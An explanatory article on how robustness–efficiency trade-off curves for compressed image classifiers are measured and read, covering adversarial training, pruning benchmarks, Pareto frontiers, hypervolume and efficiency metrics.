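# Robustness–efficiency trade-off curves for image classifiers: how they are measured and what they can show

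## Background: attacks on image classifiers and ways to shrink them

A robustness–efficiency trade-off curve is a plot used to compare image classifiers, the neural networks that assign a label such as "truck" or "frog" to a picture. One axis shows the size of the network or the computation it needs. The other shows the share of test pictures it labels correctly, often for both the original pictures and versions deliberately altered to cause mistakes. Engineers care about size because they want to run classifiers on phones, cameras and other small devices. They also care about tampering because people have reasons to fool some of these devices, such as a car's camera or a face-recognition lock.

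### Classifiers and the attacks on them

A computer stores a colour picture as a list of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. A classifier is a function that maps this list to one label from a fixed set. It has many adjustable numbers, called weights. Researchers train the classifier by showing it labelled pictures, computing a loss (a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability) and changing each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Its clean accuracy is the share of pictures it labels correctly in a set that was not used for training.

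Work on small, robust classifiers relies on a few standard image datasets. CIFAR-10 contains tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and SVHN contains digits from photographs of house numbers. ImageNet is far bigger, with 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images in its 2012 edition. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) tested their compression method on that edition in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*.

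An image classifier can be highly accurate on clean images and still fail on images that look the same to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, changed correctly classified pictures too slightly for a person to notice, and got the network to label a series of unrelated objects "ostrich". They named such pictures adversarial examples. Random noise does much less harm. A classifier of handwritten digits still got about half of them right when noise made them barely legible, but it got none right on adversarial versions that looked almost unchanged.

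Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple explanation for why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. Suppose the score for "truck" were a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who raises each value by ε where its weight is positive, and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative, changes the score by εmn. No single shift is visible, but their total effect grows with n. With 3,000 values, an average weight of 0.01 and a shift of 0.03, the score changes by 0.9. Random shifts would mostly cancel out. Real networks aren't weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

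An attack needs a limit, or the exercise is pointless. As Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out, anyone who may move each value by more than half the scale can turn every picture uniformly grey. The usual limit is a budget in the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255 means eight steps on the 0–255 scale, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Every other value in the picture may move just as far at the same time. (Some papers write ε = 8 and others ε = 8/255 for the same thing, depending on whether they rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1.)

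Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. An attack searches for a change that makes the network misclassify a picture, and it can miss one that exists. The measured figure is therefore an upper limit on the share of pictures that the network would classify correctly under every change within the budget. For this reason, many researchers now report results under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks.

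### Training against the attack

The main defence is to train on attacked pictures. Mądry and colleagues wrote this adversarial training as a single problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the change to the image and L for the loss. In the inner part, the attacker finds the change within the budget that makes the loss as high as possible. The defender solves the outer part by choosing weights that keep the average of these worst-case losses low.

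Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a real network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. One step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

In the earlier example, the red value is 120. On CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 8 and a step size α of 2, so this value must stay between 112 and 128. The attack starts at a random point in that range, say 125. For every value in the picture, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. If increasing the red value raises the loss, the attack adds 2, bringing it to 127. The attack uses only the sign of the slope, so the step is the same size however steep the slope is. Another step up would bring the value to 129, outside the permitted range, so the projection Π sets it back to 128. All the other values change by the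 same rule at the same time, and after seven steps the altered picture goes into training with its correct label.

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is an older attack that needs less computation because it takes only one step, of size ε. Mądry and colleagues found that a network trained on this attack with a large ε overfitted to the narrow set of pictures the attack produces and had no robustness against PGD.

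If the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum, Danskin's theorem implies that lowering the loss on attacked pictures solves the outer problem, even though the worst-case picture changes whenever the weights do. Neither condition holds for these networks, but when Mądry and colleagues trained networks this way, the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy and makes training slower. Their wide network for CIFAR-10 reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Each of the seven attack steps also adds a forward and backward pass to every update, so an update takes about eight times the computation. These figures are from 2017, but *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) still describes adversarial training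 as the most effective defence, with the same two drawbacks.

### Ways to shrink a network

Pruning permanently sets some of a network's weights to zero. Han and colleagues used a three-step method that much of the later work has kept: train the network, remove every weight whose absolute value is below a threshold, and retrain what is left. They cut AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without losing accuracy. With retraining, accuracy did not begin to drop until about a tenth of the weights remained, compared with about a third without it.

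A separate choice is whether to remove single weights or whole filters. Removing single weights sets them to zero but leaves the network the same shape, and ordinary hardware gains little speed from the zeros. A filter is a small block of weights that slides across the image and produces one map of responses. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (Li, Kadav and colleagues, 2016) removed whole filters, along with their maps and the weights in the next layer that acted on those maps, which left an ordinary but smaller network. This cut the arithmetic in VGG-16, a widely used network, by 34% on CIFAR-10, and the error after retraining was 6.60%, against 6.75% before pruning. But at equal sparsity (the share of weights set to zero), pruning single weights usually keeps more accuracy than pruning filters.

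Pruning methods also differ in when they remove weights. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) classifies 26 methods designed to preserve robust accuracy. Fifteen of them prune after training, as Han and colleagues did. Five prune during training, removing some weights and restoring others while keeping the total fixed. The other six are described as pruning before training, although they use a preliminary run to identify a promising subset of the weights. The researchers then train that subset alone, usually from its original starting values. Most of the 26 methods count as adversarial pruning because they search for the subset of weights with the lowest worst-case loss, as defined in the min-max problem, instead of the lowest loss on clean pictures.

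Quantization keeps all the weights but stores each one less precisely. For instance, storing weights as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers takes a quarter of the memory. It is simple to quantize a finished network, but quantizing during training usually loses less accuracy, despite being more work, because the remaining training can adapt to the rounding, as *Model Compression and Hardware-Aware Acceleration for Deep Learning on FPGAs* (2026) explains.

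Low-rank factorization replaces a large table of weights with the product of two thin ones. A table with m rows and n columns has mn entries, while its two factors have r(m + n) in total, where the engineer chooses r. For a 512 × 512 table and r = 32, the factors have 32,768 entries, one-eighth of the original 262,144. A common way to find the factors is singular value decomposition, which splits the table into components ordered by size so that the engineer can keep only the largest. *Speeding up Convolutional Neural Networks with Low Rank Expansions* (2014), which reported an early test on a network that reads text in photographs, found a 4.5-fold speedup with a 1% drop in accuracy.

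Distillation trains a new, smaller network (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher). *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton et al., 2015) describes the usual version. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities for all the labels, which carry more information than the correct label alone. For example, a picture that the teacher rates as part cat, part dog probably lies near the border between the two. Teachers tend to give nearly all the probability to one label, which obscures this information, so the method divides their scores by a "temperature" T before converting them to probabilities. At T = 1, scores of 8, 4 and 0 for cat, dog and truck become probabilities of 98%, 2% and almost zero. At T = 4, they become 67%, 24% and 9%, which gives the student a stronger signal that this cat looks more like a dog than like a truck.

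These methods can be combined. For example, one method in the survey by Piras and colleagues uses a robust dense (unpruned) network as the teacher and a pruned copy of it as the student. The order of the steps matters, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), because each step changes what the next one starts from.

### Why the two aims seemed to conflict

If training images are points on a plane, a straight line might separate the trucks from the ships. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can move each point anywhere within a square that extends ε along each axis, so a robust classifier has to keep the whole square on the correct side. The line that separated the points may cut through some of these squares, in which case the boundary has to bend around them. Mądry and colleagues used this picture to argue that robust classification needs a larger network.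 When they trained small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label. A pruned network has fewer weights and can represent fewer bends, so Piras and colleagues expect pruning to be harder on a robust boundary than on an ordinary one.

The geometric argument is sound, but it ignores how much spare capacity a trained network has. AlexNet kept its accuracy after losing eight-ninths of its weights. A robust network may have less spare capacity, and the argument doesn't show whether removing weights starts to hurt it at 50% sparsity or at 99%. Early experiments didn't settle the question either. Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) reviewed them in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* and found some reports that compression helped robustness and others that it hurt.

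### Reading a typical figure

*Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2019) contains a good example of a trade-off figure. It has four columns, one for each pairing of network and dataset, and the datasets include CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The top row shows clean accuracy and the bottom row shows accuracy under a PGD attack, both plotted against compression ratio. Each method has its own curve, and a dashed black line marks the uncompressed model.

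The top row alone would mislead a buyer. On CIFAR-10 the best clean accuracy belongs to ordinary pruning with no defence, and in the row below, the same networks do very badly. Some questions help with this figure and with others like it:

- What does the horizontal axis count, and in which direction? Gui and colleagues counted the bits needed to store the weights and divided the compressed size by the original. Their 0.05 is therefore what many other papers call 20× compression, and smaller numbers mean smaller networks. Storage in bits also isn't running time.
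- What was the attacker allowed to do? On CIFAR-10 the main figure uses seven PGD steps and a budget of 4/255, half of the 8/255 that Piras and colleagues used. A robust accuracy read off this plot doesn't belong beside one from theirs.
- What is the dashed line? A compressed network that matches its dense version has lost nothing, but that is only impressive if the dense version was well trained.
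- Do the curves differ in anything besides the method of compression? The ordinary pruning curve comes from networks that never had adversarial training. Its poor showing under attack may owe more to the missing defence than to the missing weights, and the gap between that curve and the others can't separate the two.

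## Dominance, trade-off curves and Pareto frontiers

A trade-off plot usually offers more than one reasonable choice of network. One network may be very small but weak under attack, while another resists attacks but makes more mistakes on ordinary images. A doorbell maker and a bank could rightly choose different networks from the same plot, although some networks would be bad choices for both.

### Dominance

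Give each network a score on every quantity of interest, written so that higher is better. Accuracy already has this form. For size, sparsity will do, since a network with more zeros is smaller. If $f_i(a)$ is the score of network a on quantity i, then a dominates b when

$$f_i(a) \ge f_i(b)\ \text{for every } i \quad\text{and}\quad f_j(a) > f_j(b)\ \text{for at least one } j.$$

One network dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) state the same rule for costs, where lower is better, in *Mind the Gap*. The networks that no other network dominates form the Pareto frontier. A buyer can ignore the rest, because each has a replacement that is no worse on any measure.

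Dominance depends only on the order of the scores on each axis, so plotting size on a logarithmic scale does not change which networks are dominated. It is also easy for a network to be undominated. A network smaller than all the others in a collection is on the frontier however badly it classifies, and each extra axis gives a poor network another chance to rank first on something.

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) plotted an early frontier for image classifiers. They compared 18 ImageNet networks, from AlexNet (2012) to NASNet (2017), on clean accuracy and on distortion, meaning the smallest image change with which their attack succeeded. The test images came from a random set of 1,000. Six networks were on the frontier, with AlexNet at the robust end and NASNet at the accurate end. On a curve fitted to those six, distortion falls linearly as the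 logarithm of the error rate falls. The fitted distortion at NASNet's accuracy of 82.7% is about three-tenths of its value at AlexNet's 56.9%.

They didn't use size as an axis. They concluded that architecture mattered more than size, since networks of the same family had similar robustness at different depths. If they had added size, the smallest network, a MobileNet with half a million weights and 41.5% clean accuracy, would have joined the frontier simply because no other network was smaller. All 18 networks were also trained in the ordinary way, without attacked pictures. Their frontier therefore describes what designers had built by 2017 while pursuing clean accuracy, and it doesn't establish a limit on what anyone could build.

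### What the lines on a plot stand for

Authors use the same kind of line to plot three different things. A trade-off curve joins the results of one method as its size or compute setting varies. An empirical frontier joins the undominated networks among those measured. The attainable frontier would join the best results that any method could reach at each size or compute level, and it has never been observed. Feurer and colleagues likewise note that a search over training settings is usually not guaranteed to find the best solutions, so its output only approximates the true frontier.

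On the attainable frontier, accuracy can't fall as the allowance of weights grows, because a network with 5% of its weights left also counts as a network with at most 10% left. Measured trade-off curves often break this rule because of the method, the training run or the measurement, not because small networks have a benefit that large ones can't have.

New measurements can only push an empirical frontier outwards. If scores were exact, the attainable frontier would lie at least as far out. But measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true value, and a lucky set of test images can inflate any score, so a measured point may lie beyond anything attainable.

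### A table worked by hand

An empirical frontier is only useful if the measurements are comparable. Piras and colleagues tried to make measurements of adversarial pruning comparable by running the available code themselves on fixed networks. They tested ten implementations that remove single weights, at sparsities of 90%, 95% and 99%, and four that remove filters, at 50%, 75% and 90%. Using two networks (ResNet18 and VGG16) and two datasets (CIFAR-10 and SVHN), they produced 168 pruned models and attacked each with AutoAttack on the entire test set, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

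The scores belong to the code as the team managed to run it. On CIFAR-10, their results for the methods MAD and RST fell short of the published ones by roughly 5 and 15 percentage points. They also trained HYDRA without the additional data that its inventors had used. These are the 30 results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 after removing single weights, with clean accuracy before the slash and robust accuracy after it, in per cent:

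| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADMM | 80.54 / 43.68 | 79.33 / 42.56 | 71.17 / 37.21 |
| HYDRA | 76.74 / 43.34 | 76.16 / 42.45 | 72.21 / 38.80 |
| HARP | 83.38 / 45.40 | **83.38 / 45.69** | **83.11 / 45.50** |
| PwoA | 83.29 / 45.35 | 82.58 / 41.25 | 76.33 / 28.95 |
| MAD | 73.67 / 41.10 | 70.70 / 38.96 | 58.90 / 29.26 |
| Li20 | 77.39 / 41.31 | 73.54 / 39.29 | 59.42 / 31.37 |
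| RST | 60.92 / 14.31 | 56.93 / 16.76 | 48.90 / 15.16 |
| RobustBird | 78.16 / 43.35 | 79.27 / 44.60 | 69.36 / 37.08 |
| TwinRep | 76.37 / 42.93 | 73.19 / 41.47 | 64.97 / 36.10 |
| FlyingBird | **80.69 / 46.49** | **77.42 / 46.10** | 75.40 / 42.02 |

The bold entries form the frontier in sparsity, clean accuracy and robust accuracy together. A quick way to find it is to take a strong point at the highest sparsity and cross out every point it dominates. HARP at 99% sparsity dominates 24 of the other 29 points. Among the five left, HARP at 95% dominates both PwoA at 90% and HARP at 90%, which has the same clean accuracy, lower robust accuracy and twice as many weights. FlyingBird's two remaining points have the highest robust accuracies in the table, so they are also on the frontier.

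HARP prunes after training, using a learned importance score for each weight, and FlyingBird prunes during training. Both choose a separate sparsity for each layer, and Piras and colleagues suspect that this is why the two methods lead.

The frontier depends on the choice of axes. If clean accuracy is left out, HARP at 95% sparsity drops off the frontier because FlyingBird at the same sparsity is 0.41 points more accurate under attack. A plot of robust accuracy against size alone would not show that HARP is 5.96 points more accurate on clean images.

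The frontier also depends on how the author treats ties. Some authors remove a network only if another one is better on every axis. No network here is sparser than 99%, so under that rule all ten methods would be on the frontier, including RST with 15.16% robust accuracy. The frontier would grow from 4 points to 14.

The choice of network affects which points are undominated more than the reproduction problems do. Adding 5 percentage points to both of MAD's accuracies at each sparsity, and 15 to both of RST's, would leave the same four points undominated. On VGG16, however, seven points are undominated: all three of HARP's, and those of FlyingBird and HYDRA at 90% and 95% sparsity.

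### How firm is a narrow win?

HARP also dominates PwoA when both have 90% sparsity, by 0.09 points on clean pictures and 0.05 under attack. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, so these leads amount to nine pictures and five. A different 10,000 pictures of the same kind would have given different scores. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n pictures is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.454 \times 0.546}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.005,$$

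or about 0.5 percentage points, ten times HARP's lead under attack.

That comparison slightly understates the evidence for HARP, because it ignores that both networks were tested on the same pictures. A paired test uses only the pictures that exactly one network got right, and checks whether they split more unevenly between the networks than coin tosses would. In the best case for HARP, the two networks disagreed on just five attacked pictures and HARP got all five right. Five coin tosses all land on the same side with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, so even then the lead would miss the usual 5% threshold. Real networks disagree on far more pictures.

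The same test suggests that, of the two differences between HARP and FlyingBird at 95%, only HARP's lead on clean pictures is significant. FlyingBird leads by 41 pictures under attack, which would be significant only if the networks disagreed on fewer than about 440 of the 10,000. That seems unlikely for two networks that each fail on more than half of the attacked pictures. HARP leads by 596 on clean pictures. In the worst case for HARP, the two networks never get the same picture wrong and disagree on 3,920. The standard error would then be about 63 pictures, and HARP's lead would still be more than nine times that. The plot without clean accuracy therefore shows only FlyingBird's lead, which is probably not significant.

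Noisy scores can make one network appear to dominate an equally good one, even though dominance requires a win or a tie on every axis and so seems stricter than a simple ranking. This happens about half the time when the two networks are the same size and the errors in their clean and robust scores are independent.

### Training the same network twice

A paired test compares two particular networks. A claim about two methods must also account for chance in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images, which a random seed controls. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language models, found that this variation was roughly twice as large as the sampling error of its 1,000-question benchmark. The ratio may differ for image classifiers, but training variation and sampling error are still separate sources of error. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues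 (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, recommend repeating the whole procedure with different data samples, starting weights and training settings, but acknowledge that this often takes too much computation. Adversarial training increases the computation further.

*S2AP* (Piras, Zhao et al., 2025) retrained HARP and HYDRA on the same network at the same sparsities, and attacked them with AutoAttack at the same budget. At 90% sparsity, the standard deviation of robust accuracy was 0.24 points for HARP and 1.34 for HYDRA, both much larger than a difference of 0.05 points.

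The averages differed by much more than that. At 90% sparsity, HARP's accuracy under attack was 49.47%, up from 45.40% in the earlier benchmark. At 99%, it was 42.24%, down from 45.50%. The trade-off curve between these two sparsities was flat in the earlier benchmark but now drops by more than seven points. HARP's standard deviations were so small that seeds alone can hardly explain this, so something in the training recipe probably differed.

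Putting the three new HARP results into the old table changes its frontier. HARP at 99% now dominates 16 of the other methods' points instead of 24. Both FlyingBird points leave the frontier, and PwoA at 90%, which HARP had dominated by only a handful of images, joins it. The four bold entries are therefore weak evidence about which methods are best. The new frontier isn't a better ranking either, since nobody gave FlyingBird the same new training.

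Many small wins can be more convincing than any one of them. *S2AP* adds a step to existing methods to find a choice of weights that stays good when the importance scores shift slightly. On CIFAR-10, the step raised robust accuracy in 23 of 24 comparisons, usually by less than a point. So many wins would be extremely unlikely if the step had no effect and the comparisons were independent, but they weren't fully independent because the same methods and networks recur. The researchers also chose the step's strength for each network to maximize robust accuracy, and the original methods had no such setting to tune.

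Tuning of this kind biases scores upward, and so does selecting the best results to form a frontier. Suppose ten methods are equally robust and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the ten scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average. A frontier consists of results selected this way, so it overstates robustness more as researchers add methods, seeds and settings, even if none of them is an improvement.

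The usual remedy is to select the best models on one set of images and score them on another. Feurer and colleagues point out that, with several objectives, some of the selected models may dominate others on the new data, so the selected set is no longer a frontier. More data reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) proves that a measured frontier can be used to find approximations to all the truly optimal models, but that it may also contain models that are close to optimal on only some of the objectives.

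### Turning a frontier into one number

When two frontiers cross, as they often do, neither set of results dominates the other. Researchers who still want a ranking commonly use the hypervolume, which is the size of the region between the frontier and a chosen reference point that is worse than every result. With two axes, this is the area covered by rectangles that each have the reference point and one result at opposite corners. An advantage of this measure, described in *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013), is that if one set of results dominates another, its hypervolume is always larger. But a larger hypervolume doesn't imply dominance, because the frontiers may cross. In that case, the choice of reference point can determine which set ranks higher.

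FlyingBird and HARP cross in the table above. FlyingBird is more robust at 90% and 95% sparsity, and HARP is far more robust at 99%. The areas below use only sparsity and robust accuracy, with 40% as the reference for robust accuracy throughout:

| Size axis | Reference for size | FlyingBird | HARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity in per cent | 80% | 103 | **107** |
| Sparsity in per cent | 0% (dense) | **623** | 563 |
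| Logarithm of compression ratio | 1× (dense) | 9.7 | **11.2** |

All three rows use the same measurements. With the reference at 80%, HARP ranks above FlyingBird. Moving the reference to 0%, the dense network, adds a wide strip on the left of the plot where neither method has any results. FlyingBird then ranks higher because its higher best score fills more of that strip. The last row keeps this reference but measures size as the base-10 logarithm of the compression ratio. This gives the step from 95% to 99% a much larger share of the axis, and HARP ranks higher again.

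One convention, used in *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026), places the reference point a tenth of the range beyond the worst value on each axis. The paper warns that any result outside this point contributes nothing. On the sparsity axis, the rule puts the point at 89.1%, which favours HARP. A convention stops authors from choosing the point that suits them, but the answer still depends on where the point is.

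Feurer and colleagues used hypervolume to measure how well a frontier holds up on new data. They tuned a random forest on credit records and selected the undominated settings using one part of the data. On another part, they computed an optimistic hypervolume, which counts only the selected models that no other selected model now dominates, and a pessimistic one, which counts only those that dominate none of the others. When the search grew from 200 settings to 500, the hypervolume on the selection data rose from 0.643 to 0.656. On the new data, the optimistic hypervolume also rose, but the pessimistic one fell from 0.606 to 0.572. A user who relied on the selection data could therefore have ended up with a worse model after the larger search.

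The area under a frontier is the same idea with the reference point usually at zero. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, 2025) used it to compare seven ways of adapting a large pretrained image classifier to a new task. They tested each network repeatedly during fine-tuning, with a 15-step PGD attack at a budget of 1/255. Accuracy kept rising, while robust accuracy peaked early and then declined. Each frontier therefore consists of snapshots from different moments in training. To compute the area, they extended both ends of the frontier to the axes.

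BitFit, which changes only the constant terms in the network, had the largest areas on the two simplest datasets: 0.21 on CIFAR-10, where the average for the seven methods was 0.12, and 0.10 on CIFAR-100. Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules, had the largest areas on the other three. Its area was 57.5% above the average on Stanford Dogs and 24% above it on Caltech-256, according to the paper's table, although the abstract gives the 57.5% figure for Caltech-256. The two methods were close on Caltech-256, with areas of 0.34 for Compacter and 0.33 for BitFit.

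This kind of area can hide differences that matter to a user. A single snapshot with 90% clean accuracy and 10% robust accuracy has an area of 0.09, and so does one with 30% of each, though few people would want the second. Someone who needs at least 80% clean accuracy should set the reference point at that clean accuracy, which may change the ranking. *MO-CAPO* (2026) adds that, for hypervolume in general, comparing one method's pessimistic total with another's optimistic total gives no information about specific solutions on the frontier.

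### Mixing two networks at random

The points on a straight line plotted between two results don't represent trained networks. Some of them can still be reached without training another network, by keeping both networks and, for each incoming picture, choosing network A with probability p and network B otherwise. The mixture's clean accuracy is the weighted average of the two networks' clean accuracies, as *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) sets out for the corresponding error. Its average computation per picture is the average of theirs, with the same weights.

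Robust accuracy can be even better than the average. Write $L_A(\delta) = 1$ if the change δ fools network A and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for B. An attacker who has to choose the change before the random draw succeeds with a probability of at most

$$\max_\delta\big[\,pL_A(\delta) + (1-p)L_B(\delta)\,\big] \;\le\; p\max_\delta L_A(\delta) + (1-p)\max_\delta L_B(\delta).$$

The right-hand side is the weighted average of the two networks' failures. The left-hand side is smaller for any image where both networks have a weakness but no single change exploits both. A bound in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) limits the gain. Under that bound, no mixture of FlyingBird at 90% and HARP at 99% could exceed about 73% robust accuracy, and nothing suggests that a mixture would come close.

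The attacker must also have only one try. Someone who can keep submitting the same altered picture will succeed once the random draw picks a network that the picture fools. The mixture then fails whenever either network would, so its robust accuracy may be lower than that of either network alone.

Mixing two networks gives another test of the frontier in the table. FlyingBird at 90% sparsity keeps 10% of its weights, and HARP at 99% keeps 1%. Using FlyingBird for four pictures in nine and HARP for the rest uses 5% of the weights on average, the same as a network with 95% sparsity. The mixture has 82.03% clean accuracy and at least 45.94% robust accuracy. FlyingBird at 95% has 77.42% and 46.10%, so its robust accuracy is at most 0.16 points higher than the mixture's, while its clean accuracy is 4.6 points lower.

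But the mixture can't reach the line if the horizontal axis is memory, because the device has to store both networks. Together they take up 11% of the original weights, which is more than either network alone and more than twice the 5% given by the line. Mixing also doesn't help when every answer has to arrive within a fixed time. Each picture goes through one whole network, so the slower network has to meet the limit by itself.

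## The efficiency axis: weights, bits, operations, time and energy

A single network's position on a plot, like that of the mixture of FlyingBird and HARP, depends on what the horizontal axis measures. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compared families of ImageNet classifiers on several measures of efficiency. EfficientNets, which a search procedure had tuned to use few operations, were on the frontier when the axis showed the number of weights or operations, but Swin Transformers dominated them when it showed images processed per second on a graphics processor (GPU).

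### Counting weights

If every nonzero weight takes the same space and zeros take none, a network with sparsity s has a compression ratio (original size divided by compressed size) of 1/(1 − s).

| Sparsity | Original ÷ compressed | Compressed ÷ original |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.1 |
| 95% | 20 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 100 | 0.01 |

Papers use these terms inconsistently. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, reviewed 81 papers and found that many used "compression ratio" to mean the share of the network removed, which is sparsity. A column headed "Pruned%" gave the share of weights removed in some papers and the share remaining in others. The two readings agree at 50%, but "90%" could mean that either one-tenth or nine-tenths of the weights remain.

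*Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (He and Chen, 2026) still uses "50% compression ratio" to mean that half the weights are removed, which is a ratio of 2 in the table above. *Investigating Target Class Influence on Neural Network Compressibility for Energy-Autonomous Avian Monitoring* (2026) applies the same convention, one minus the fraction kept, to operations.

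### Counting operations

A convolutional layer uses every weight in its filters again at each position in the picture. Suppose the filters are k × k, the layer takes in $c_{in}$ channels (maps of responses) and puts out $c_{out}$, and each output map has h × w positions. Then

$$\text{weights} = k^2 c_{in} c_{out}, \qquad \text{multiply-adds} = k^2 c_{in} c_{out}\, h w,$$

where a multiply-add is one multiplication plus the addition of its result to a running sum.

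In the version of ResNet18 that researchers use for CIFAR-10, a late 3×3 layer can have 64 times as many weights as an early one but perform the same number of multiply-adds, 37.7 million. The early layer has 64 channels in and out at 32×32 positions, so it uses each of its 36,864 weights 1,024 times. The late layer has 512 channels in and out at only 4×4 positions, so it uses each of its 2.36 million weights 16 times.

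The whole network is just as lopsided:

| Part of the network | Share of weights | Share of multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|
| First layer and 64-channel stage | 1.3% | 27.5% |
| 128-channel stage | 4.7% | 24.2% |
| 256-channel stage | 18.8% | 24.2% |
| 512-channel stage | 75.1% | 24.2% |

Removing 90% of the weights in the last stage makes the network 68% sparse but leaves 78% of its multiply-adds. Removing 68% of the weights in every layer gives the same sparsity but leaves 32% of the multiply-adds. The two networks would be at the same point on a sparsity axis, although the first needs about 2.4 times as much arithmetic as the second.

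At 99% sparsity the range is wider still. The network keeps about 112,000 weights, which would need 21% of the original multiply-adds if they were all in the 64-channel stage and 0.3% if they were all in the last stage. Neither network would work, because the other stages would be empty, but they show that equally sparse networks can need very different amounts of computation. HARP and FlyingBird both choose a separate sparsity for each layer, so the earlier frontier, which used sparsity, might have different members if it used multiply-adds instead.

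Blalock and colleagues saw such a reversal when they pruned ResNet-18 on ImageNet. One group of methods removed the lowest-scoring weights anywhere in the network, and another removed the same fraction from every layer. The network-wide methods were more accurate at a given size, but the layer-by-layer methods were more accurate at a given number of multiply-adds. The network-wide methods must have kept more of the weights that the network uses at many positions. Blalock and colleagues recommend always reporting both the compression ratio and the theoretical speedup, which is the original number of multiply-adds divided by the new one.

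Operation counts are themselves unreliable. Papers usually report them as FLOPs, for floating-point operations, but some count a multiply-add as one operation and others as two. For AlexNet on ImageNet, Blalock and colleagues found figures of 371 million, 724 million and 1.5 billion in three papers, a fourfold range that the difference in convention can't fully explain. Dividing one paper's dense figure by another's pruned figure could therefore misstate the reduction from pruning by a factor of four.

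Neither count covers the memory that a network needs while it runs. The early ResNet18 layer outputs 65,536 numbers, and the late one 8,192. The device has to hold these outputs, called activations, until the next layer has used them, and setting individual weights to zero doesn't reduce their number. On a chip with little working memory, the early layers may determine whether the network fits, even though they contain almost none of the weights. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022), a survey, recommends the number of activations as a proxy for memory traffic and a useful guide to running time.

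### Counting bits

Gui and colleagues put pruning and quantization on one axis by measuring size in bits. Their formula, for a method they call ATMC, is

$$\text{size} = b \times (\text{number of nonzero weights}) + \text{storage for the quantization thresholds},$$

where b is the number of bits per weight. At 8 bits, each surviving weight takes one of at most 256 values, which the method learns during training. The device stores an 8-bit label for each weight, plus a table that turns labels into values.

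The uncompressed ResNet34 in the ATMC experiments takes 680,482,816 bits, or 21.3 million weights at 32 bits each. If 1% of the weights are kept at 8 bits each, they take about 1.7 million bits, a 400-fold reduction. The tables aren't negligible at this scale. ATMC builds each layer from three matrices, each with its own table of values, and a full table of 256 values takes 8,192 bits at 32 bits per value. Across 34 layers, the tables could add as much as 0.84 million bits.

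The formula also leaves out where the surviving weights belong. A list of 213,000 values is useless without their positions. If a share p of the weights survives at random positions, no lossless code can record the pattern in fewer bits per position, on average, than the entropy

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

For p = 0.01 this is 0.081 bits per position. Over 21.3 million positions, that adds another 1.7 million bits, as much as the weights themselves. A simpler scheme that uses one bit for every position would need 21.3 million bits.

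ATMC needs somewhat more than this because it writes a layer's weights as W = UV + C and spreads the nonzero entries over U, V and C. These matrices together have at least three times as many positions as W, so storing the positions of the nonzero entries takes at least about 2.1 million bits if they are random. Counting positions and full tables, the network is about 150 times smaller than the original.

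The omission matters more as networks get sparser. The minimum cost of the positions, per surviving weight and with an ordinary single matrix, is:

| Weights left | Bits for the value | Bits for the position |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 4.7 |
| 1% | 8 | 8.1 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 11.4 |

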